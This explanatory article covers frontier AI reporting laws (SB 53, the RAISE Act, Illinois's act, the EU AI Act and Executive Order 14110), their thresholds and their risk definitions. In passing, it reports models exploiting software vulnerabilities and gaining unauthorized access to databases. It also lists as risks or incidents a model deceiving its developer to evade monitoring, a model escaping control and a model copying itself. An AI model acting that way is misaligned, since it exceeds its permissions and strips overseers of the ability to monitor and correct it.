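# Mandatory reporting by frontier AI developers and its link to voluntary risk frameworks

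## What frontier AI reporting duties are and which laws impose them

Frontier AI reporting duties are legal obligations on the companies that build the most capable AI models. These companies must tell the public, a government agency or both how they manage severe risks, what they know about a new model, and when a dangerous incident has occurred. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws since 2025, and the European Union's AI Act contains comparable rules. These laws rely heavily on voluntary guidance, including the companies' own safety policies, so legislation only partly determines what a company must report.

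### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines it as a "foundation model" that its developer trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A foundation model learns from a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. This includes the model behind a chatbot but not a program that only reads X-rays.

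That number is the model's training compute. Training adjusts the model's weights, a huge collection of numbers inside it, until its outputs improve. Each adjustment takes additions and multiplications, which engineers count as floating-point operations, or FLOP. A machine performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 of them, and ten thousand such machines would need about four months. The Californian count covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or other material modification, so a developer that builds on an older model has to add the old total to the new one.

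Compute is a fairly crude proxy for danger, but it is practical because a developer can count it and usually estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can list in advance everything a model will be able to do. The California Legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The thresholds that determine who falls under each law differ between the American and European regimes.

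### Why governments want reports

A developer knows far more about its models than any official does. It holds the training records, test results and usage logs, and it may run a model internally for months before outsiders learn it exists. Officials mostly see the finished product and whatever the company chooses to publish.

This gap matters more when legislators do not yet know which rules would work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Acting early risks entrenching ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. Mandatory reporting is a way to gather evidence while the larger decisions remain open. In the report's account, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, since they hold much of the expertise, and gives public bodies the means to check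 the companies' claims. The report also argues that the risks are no longer hypothetical, because models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

This reasoning has support on more than one political side. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute also treats mandated transparency as the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records the objection from critics of the act that even reporting could unduly burden developers and slow innovation. The act's drafters partly addressed this concern by putting the heavier duties only on the largest companies and by letting developers report on a new model in the "system card" or "model card", the technical summary that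 many companies already publish.

A report does not by itself close the gap between what developers and officials know. An official who could not have assessed the model alone will also struggle to notice what the developer left out. SB 53 helps somewhat by barring materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protecting employees who report dangers, but officials still depend a good deal on the developer's candour.

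### Four kinds of report

To illustrate the duties, suppose a company earns more than 500 million dollars a year, which makes it a "large frontier developer" under SB 53. It trains a new frontier model in spring, lets its own engineers use it over the summer, and sells access to customers in autumn.

The company must keep a safety framework on its website, setting out its written policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The act defines this narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident of a listed type. The listed types include a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control.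 The framework describes the company's general approach, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The company must review the framework every year and, after any material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Over the summer the public hears nothing about the new model, but the state may learn about it from the company's internal-use summary. The company must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The summary is due every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule.

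The company must publish a transparency report by the day of the autumn release. The report must include basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Because the company is large, it must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must publish only the basic product information.

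The company must file the fourth kind of report with Cal OES within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights that results in injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

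The framework and the transparency report are public, while the internal-use summary and the incident report go to the state and are exempt from California's public records law. The California Legislature justified the secrecy by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES will publish an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about incidents.

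New York and Illinois use the same four kinds. The European rules overlap with them only in part. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a provider (the AI Act's word for a developer that puts a model on the market) must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. None of the three state laws requires notice of a model still in development. Under the AI Act, providers of these advanced models must also assess and mitigate "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. These risks include harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office,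 the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Article 55 of the act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires these reports "without undue delay" but sets no fixed number of days.

### Duties and voluntary standards

A duty here means something a law compels a developer to do, normally with a penalty for failure. California's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, and the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover. A voluntary standard is published guidance that no law by itself compels anyone to follow, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (the NIST AI RMF). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is also voluntary. Developers may sign it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties, and most of the relevant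 providers have done so.

Safety frameworks were a voluntary practice before they became a legal duty. The California Legislature found that major developers were already writing and publishing them as an industry practice, but that not all were reporting consistently or in enough detail. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) contains nearly the same finding, almost word for word. Both states then required large frontier developers to have a framework but left most of its substance to them, including the choice of risk thresholds and safeguards. Once a developer has published its framework, failing to comply with it violates the law.

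Legislators combine legal duties with voluntary standards because technical practice changes faster than statutes, and companies and standards bodies have most of the expertise needed to write the technical content. Unlike a voluntary document, a statute requires every covered developer to take part and can impose financial penalties for broken commitments.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to meet these duties breaks the law but does not face a fine under the act. The penalty clauses in New York and Illinois have the same limit.

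### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislators first tried a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have regulated how companies build frontier models as well as what they disclose. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, its most contested provisions would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut a model down completely before initial training began. Developers would also have had to hire independent auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Opponents particularly criticized the shutdown requirement as technically infeasible and as a barrier to open-source development, in which a company releases a model for others to download and modify.

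Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto statement, he called for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which led to the creation of an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group's report emphasized whistleblower protections and alignment with leading safety practices, and was the first to outline the "trust but verify" approach. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 followed, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

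The new act kept essentially only the reporting requirements. It dropped the shutdown and pre-training requirements and the compulsory audits, extended the ordinary incident deadline to 15 days, and capped penalties at a flat $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have since adopted the 72-hour deadline that the act abandoned, and Illinois has also adopted yearly independent audits.

### The main laws and their dates

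| Law | Signed or adopted | In force | Who receives the reports to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Cal OES |
| New York: Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by S. 8828 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | A new office within the Department of Financial Services |
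| Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
| European Union: AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 13 June 2024 | Act in force 1 August 2024; these rules apply from 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | AI Office |

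In early December 2026, only the Californian and European duties are binding. SB 53's text doesn't include a start date. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) gives 1 January 2026, and a December 2025 article in the New York Law Journal also gave January as the expected start.

New York's governor signed first the bill and then an amendment to it, because a governor there can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators promptly amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains this practice, known as "chapter amendments". The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of any frontier model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Kathy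 Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, also points to pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The amendment repealed the original text, including the release ban, replaced it with text that closely resembles SB 53, and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

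Illinois was the third state to enact such a law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it did so despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to state regulation of AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three state laws as sharing one core template. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duties to publish a safety framework and to hire an auditor begin only in 2028, a year after the act takes effect, but incident reporting is not delayed. New York and Illinois also require a filing that California does not, which works more like a company registration than a risk report. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement naming its main owners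 and contact persons, and it must pay a share of the cost of running the scheme.

Article 113 of the EU's AI Act, in the amended version on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, applies the chapter on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 but delays the article on fines for their providers. For a year, providers had binding duties that the Commission had no power to enforce, and the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the companies. The Office still prefers these dialogues, although it can now also demand information, impose fines or have a model withdrawn. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under a clause reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

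## The 2023 US executive order: compulsory reports beside voluntary guidance

The US federal government required reports from frontier developers before any state did. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can't create new law, so any duty it puts on private companies has to rest on an existing statute. Biden's order based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law for directing industry for national defense. The order left most other AI risks to guidance and to the existing powers of federal agencies.

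The leading companies had already made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft among them and describes the order as codifying those commitments.

### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one, and from anyone with a large computing cluster.

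The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a foundation model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria was covered even if it had safeguards against misuse. California's SB 53 later covered much the same dangers in its list of catastrophic risks.

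That definition is hard to apply to a model that nobody has finished training, so the order relied on numerical thresholds that applied until Commerce set its own. A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if its training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. The lower threshold would have covered specialized models that hardly fit the order's own definition. A computing cluster counted if its machines sat in one data center, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take a little under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, but one that met the threshold could still produce a covered model within weeks or months.

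A covered developer had to report its current and planned training and the physical and digital security around it. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and how it protected them, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Finally, it had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail or do harm, and any measures it had taken in response. The owner of a cluster had to report only the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

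Because developers had to report their plans, the government could learn about a model before training began. But section 4.2 required neither public disclosure nor incident reports like those in the state laws.

The order's red-teaming clause linked compulsory reporting to voluntary guidance. Developers were to report the results of red-team tests based on guidelines that NIST, part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write. Reporting was to start about six months before that deadline. Until the guidelines existed, a company had to report any red-teaming it had done on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and on a model's ability to copy itself.

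This wording suggests that a company with no such tests had no results to report. Twenty state attorneys general read the section more broadly, as an order to run the tests too. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and one of the order's main critics, quoted their letter in his testimony to Congress, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024).

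Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. These rules would require American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their computers to train a very large model with potential uses in cyberattacks.

### The survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, began by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning covered models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that agencies had used the DPA to compel reports, especially of safety test results, and had drafted the rule for cloud companies. By the middle of the year, Commerce had published no details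 of what it was asking, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.

The order demanded information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not supply, so BIS proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. Companies would have to email BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year to report activities planned for the following six months, such as a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The notice would only have to identify the activity. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to resubmit any notice or answer that BIS found incomplete, and seven days to answer any clarifying questions, unless it asked for more time. A company with nothing more to report would still have to confirm this in each of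 the next seven quarters.

The questions had to cover the subjects listed in the order, but BIS could also ask about anything else relevant to a model's safety and reliability or to national security. This would have given officials considerable freedom to follow up on what they learned. BIS promised to keep the answers confidential under the DPA, which prohibits publication unless the president decides that withholding the information is contrary to the national defense.

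BIS kept the 10^26 threshold and left biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it raised the networking speed to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that the machines share a data center. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. At the time, all or virtually all models in use had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the rule was mostly aimed at future models. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of compute thresholds.

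The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as a proposal in a copy collected that November.

### What the order left to guidance

Section 4.2 was a small part of a very long order, in which Chilson counted 136 deliverables, including 32 new guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations.

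Besides the red-teaming guidelines, the order assigned NIST a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, another companion to its guidance on secure software, and an initiative to create benchmarks for evaluating and auditing dangerous capabilities. Nothing in the order required developers to follow any of these. The order went further for critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. The Department of Homeland Security was to build NIST's framework into safety guidelines for owners and operators, and White House officials were then to coordinate steps to make all or part of those guidelines mandatory. The mandates would have applied to infrastructure operators rather than to AI developers as such.

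Chilson warned companies against ignoring guidance just because it was voluntary. The FTC may be able to bring a deception case against a company that claims to follow a standard but does not. In lawsuits over harm, courts could also adopt NIST's testing standards as the measure of reasonable care.

The order dealt with competition, fraud, privacy and civil rights in separate parts, and assigned the work to many different agencies. The main tasks were these:

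| Subject | Agency | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | All agencies writing AI policy | Use existing powers to promote competition |
| | FTC | "Encouraged" to consider using its powers, including making rules |
| | Commerce | Open semiconductor programs to startups and small firms |
| Fraud | Independent regulators | "Encouraged" to consider using their full powers to protect consumers |
| | Federal Communications Commission | "Encouraged" to consider action on unwanted robocalls and texts that use AI |
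| Privacy | Office of Management and Budget | Review the personal data that agencies buy, including from data brokers |
| | NIST | Write guidelines for agencies on protecting individuals in shared data |
| | National Science Foundation | Fund research on privacy technology |
| Civil rights | Attorney General | Coordinate enforcement of existing law; report on AI in criminal justice |
| | Labor | Publish guidance on hiring for federal contractors |
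| | Housing and Urban Development | Issue guidance on tenant screening and housing advertisements |
| | Health and Human Services; Agriculture | Publish a plan and guidance on automated systems in public benefits |
| | Housing finance and consumer finance regulators | "Encouraged" to consider making lenders check their models for bias |

The order repeatedly uses the word "encouraged" because its definition of an agency excludes independent regulators such as the FTC. Chilson thought this mattered little in practice, since the president nominates the commissioners and his encouragement is usually effective.

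None of these harms triggered a report from a developer. If a landlord's screening software discriminated against tenants, or criminals used a chatbot to run scams, section 4.2 required nothing from the developer unless its model exceeded the compute threshold. Even then, the required report covered training, security and test results. Some findings about bias might still have reached Commerce, because the order's definition of red-teaming mentions discriminatory outputs, but developers did not have to cover bias while NIST was writing its guidelines.

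The order's closest provision to incident reporting covered health care. It gave the Department of Health and Human Services a year to set up a program, with voluntary patient safety organizations, to capture clinical errors caused by AI. The program was to include specifications for a central record of incidents that caused harm, including through bias. The order did not require model developers to contribute to it.

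### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The order invoked the DPA only in general terms. GAO, the congressional watchdog, describes three parts of the act as still in effect. Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other work, Title III lets it pay for more production, and Title VII contains general powers, including one to assess the country's industrial base. The Institute for Law & AI identified section 705, in Title VII, as the likely basis for the reports. That section lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when this is necessary or appropriate to administer the act, and it expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

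Opposition came mostly from the technology lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the act inconsistent because he had not used it to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). At a House hearing in March 2024, the chair argued that Congress had deliberately not authorized the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies.

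Chilson made the legal case against the order at that hearing. He argued that the DPA exists to increase defense production, whereas the order required confidential documents from companies that might have no government contract. He added that making law is Congress's job, and that Congress was already considering dozens of AI bills. He also argued that the DPA is an emergency power and that there was no emergency, since American companies already led the world in AI.

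The claim about emergencies looks weak, because the DPA covers defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency", as quoted by Mehra (2025) in *Executive Orders on AI*, which also criticizes the order. Mehra focuses instead on the words "enforcement or administration" in section 705. On this reading, the president may collect information only for the act's purpose of securing goods and services for national defense, and AI was not in short supply. Mehra also suggests that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find sweeping powers in a statute unless Congress clearly granted them.

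In part of the argument, Mehra attributes the order's general aims, such as reducing bias and labeling AI-generated content, to the reporting duties. Section 4.2 has the narrower stated purpose of ensuring that safe and reliable AI is available, including for national defense and protecting critical infrastructure. It is harder to determine whether reports on commercial models are closely enough related to defense production.

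BIS gave the government's fullest justification for compulsory reports in its 2024 proposal. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay internationally competitive. The government therefore had to know how many companies were building such models, or had the hardware to do so, before it could decide whether to stimulate development. BIS said the government also needed test results, because the military can't rely on a model that behaves unpredictably, and security details, because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model. It justified the questions about biological weapons and self-copying by saying the answers would show whether the defense industry needed investment to counter those dangers.

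This reasoning connects the reports to production, though its last step is weak. The Institute for Law & AI called the main public objections "legally dubious", but it found the order unusual. BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of particular industries, and had last assessed the AI sector in 1994. An open-ended reporting duty in peacetime went well beyond that practice. Nobody had sued when the institute wrote in 2024, and Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

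Even Mehra thought a narrower version could be lawful. It would need a concrete link to defense capabilities, specific threats, and measures tied to tangible defense needs. Mehra thought courts would probably defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries.

### The revocation and what survived it

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office through Executive Order 14148 (statutory notes, Counsel Stack). The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports and part of the legal authority that BIS had cited for its proposed rule, but it did not automatically cancel everything agencies had already done. Executive Order 14179, issued the same month, directed officials to review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

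NIST's risk framework predated Biden's order and did not depend on it. The 10^26 threshold reappeared in SB 53 later that year. The power to demand information also remained, because section 705 is statutory and Commerce's authority to use it comes from an earlier executive order.

The order also set a precedent for applying the DPA to AI. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) argued that Biden's reporting scheme made it harder for the company to claim that the act does not cover AI at all. But Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, which lets the government compel a company to accept and perform contracts. Rozenshtein considered this an enormous escalation from the reporting duties that Republicans had called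 overreach.

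## Which developers, models and risks the duties cover

Biden's order selected companies mainly by computing power. The state laws that later adopted its 10^26 threshold also test the size of the company and the kind of harm its model might cause. California, New York and Illinois use identical figures for all three tests. The European Union has a lower compute threshold and no revenue threshold, and it defines risk much more broadly.

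| Law | Training compute | Company size | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual gross revenue | Catastrophic risk |
| European Union | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | No revenue threshold | Systemic risk |

### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance from two numbers. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments it will learn from. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) note that compute is typically proportional to the product of model size and the number of training examples. For language models, engineers commonly use this approximation:

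training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

Suppose a company plans a model with 4 × 10^11 (400 billion) active parameters and 3 × 10^13 (30 trillion) training tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and the formula counts only these active ones.

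6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25

This is about seven times the EU threshold but only 72% of the American one. If the company stopped there, it would have to notify the AI Office, but the model would not count as a frontier model in any of the three states.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once a model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. In this example, training would pass the 10^25 threshold about a seventh of the way through. But the company could calculate the total compute once it had chosen the sizes of the model and data set, so the two weeks would probably start before training.

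Now suppose the company uses another 3 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. The total rises to 1.02 × 10^26. All three state laws count reinforcement learning, so the model is now a frontier model. In California and New York, a company that "intends to use" this much compute is a frontier developer as soon as it starts training. Illinois's definition omits those words but also includes anyone who "initiates the training of" a frontier model.

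The example exceeds the state threshold by only 2%, which is well within the error of such a rough formula. A company this close would need a better count, for instance one based on the number of chips it used, how long they ran and their actual speed. An annex to the Commission's guidelines includes a hardware-based and an architecture-based method. The state laws prescribe no method, which leaves a developer near the threshold some room to choose one that keeps it below.

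The answer may also change if a different company does the reinforcement learning. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In this example the threshold is a third of 7.2 × 10^25, or 2.4 × 10^25, so the second company would become a provider.

California's text is less clear on this point. It counts the original training run towards the model's total, but it defines a frontier developer partly by the computing power "the person has used". If that phrase covers only the computing power a company used itself, neither company reached 10^26 operations, so nobody would have to publish a transparency report on the finished model.

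### Exceptions to the European threshold

The EU has a much lower threshold for its lighter duties. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. Providers of such models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The threshold is only a guide. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even at 10^24 operations, and a model below the threshold can qualify if it is capable enough.

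Only providers of models with systemic risk have to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to belong in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Its provider can contest this when it notifies the Commission, for example by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so contesting the classification does not delay them.

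The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from the AI Act's scientific panel. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the lighter duties unless their model has systemic risk.

The three state laws have neither of these procedures. Under them, a general-purpose model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if it performs poorly, and one trained with 9 × 10^25 is not, even if its developer knows it is dangerous.

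The laws also differ on where they apply. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) limits the RAISE Act to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, California's act has no such exemption and is not expressly limited to developers based in the state. The EU rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. That can include a company that uses a model only internally, if that use affects the rights of people in the EU.

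### Company size

A frontier developer counts as large under the state laws if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI, so a carmaker that trained a frontier model would count as large because of its car sales. A small laboratory owned by a large group would also count, because the group's revenue is included. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but earned little would not count, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

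California's legislators originally set this threshold at $100 million and later raised it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the increase among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. New York's 2025 text used spending instead of revenue. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models, which would have included the well-funded start-up. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold.

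Company size mostly determines how much a developer has to disclose:

| Duty | Frontier developers covered | States |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with basic product information | All | All three |
| Report critical safety incidents | All | All three |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All | All three |
| Allow safety staff to report dangers without retaliation | All | California, Illinois |
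| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large only | All three |
| Summarize risk assessments in the transparency report | Large only | All three |
| Send the state internal-use summaries | Large only | All three |
| Give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel | Large only | California, Illinois |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the costs | Large only | New York, Illinois |
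| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large only | Illinois |

Smaller frontier developers do not have to disclose in their transparency reports whether they tested a model for its ability to help with biological weapons, so the public learns very little about risk from these companies.

### The definition of catastrophic risk

A large developer's safety framework and risk assessments have to address catastrophic risk, which all three states define in almost the same words. A danger has to meet every part of the definition to qualify.

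The risk must be "foreseeable and material", which leaves out remote or purely speculative dangers. It can come from developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, so even an unreleased model can pose such a risk. The model must "materially contribute" to the harm but need not be its only cause.

The harm must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. If a model caused a panic that cut share values by $20 billion and did no other damage, the loss would fall outside the definition.

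The harm must also arise from a single incident. Suppose an AI agent working entirely on its own stole $20,000 from each of 60,000 people. The total would be $1.2 billion, but the thefts could count as one incident or 60,000, because the statutes don't define "incident".

The incident must also involve one of the listed kinds of conduct. These include a model giving expert help with weapons, carrying out unsupervised cyberattacks, evading the control of a developer or user, or doing anything without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

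Under the definition, human control matters for cyberattacks but not for weapons. A terrorist who gets expert help with a weapon from a chatbot fits the definition, although a human is in charge throughout. A criminal group that closely supervises a model while it shuts down a power grid probably does not, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion. This omission is surprisingly large because the California Legislature named AI-enabled hacking among its main concerns.

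The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused together with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The last exclusion adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution. According to the California committee, legislators added the exclusions for public information, federal activity and share values late in the process to address opposition.

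New York's amendment weakened the RAISE Act in most respects but probably widened this definition. Gluck's comparison shows that the original 2025 text set its casualty threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries and did not list evasion of control as a separate category.

California applies the definition of catastrophic risk more broadly in its whistleblower rules, to cover danger from any foundation model. An employee responsible for safety at a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic risk from one of its smaller models, although the company's safety framework must cover only its frontier models.

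### Systemic risk in the EU

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes no casualty or dollar thresholds. A risk qualifies if it is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the Union market, either through a model's wide reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

The EU code of practice makes this more concrete. Its chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess for each model in the top group:

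- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including making such weapons easier to obtain or more destructive;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale or sophisticated attacks;
- harmful manipulation, where a model helps distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers.

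The first three overlap with the American list, though the code's cyber category also includes attacks that humans direct. Manipulation has no counterpart in the state laws. Under those laws, a model that helped change an election result would not pose a catastrophic risk unless it also caused mass casualties or enormous property damage through one of the listed kinds of conduct.

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. They first list risks that could stem from the model, using broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights, what they know about the model and similar ones, and information from the AI Office and its scientific panel. They then analyze the nature and sources of each risk, including whether it is specific to highly capable models and could spread widely. Finally, they decide which risks are systemic. Possible examples in the code include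 discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democratic processes.

This procedure gives the developer a good deal of discretion. The developer must assess the four named risks, but discrimination becomes part of the formal assessment only if the developer's own analysis finds it systemic. The AI Office can challenge that conclusion, but only if it knows enough about the model.

### Is compute a good measure?

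Compute has become the standard way to decide which models need special scrutiny, and South Korea's AI law also uses it. The California committee reasoned that AI progress comes mostly from training with more resources, so the most advanced models at any time are generally those that take the most compute. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but values it because it combines model size and data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts most small companies without a separate test of their finances.

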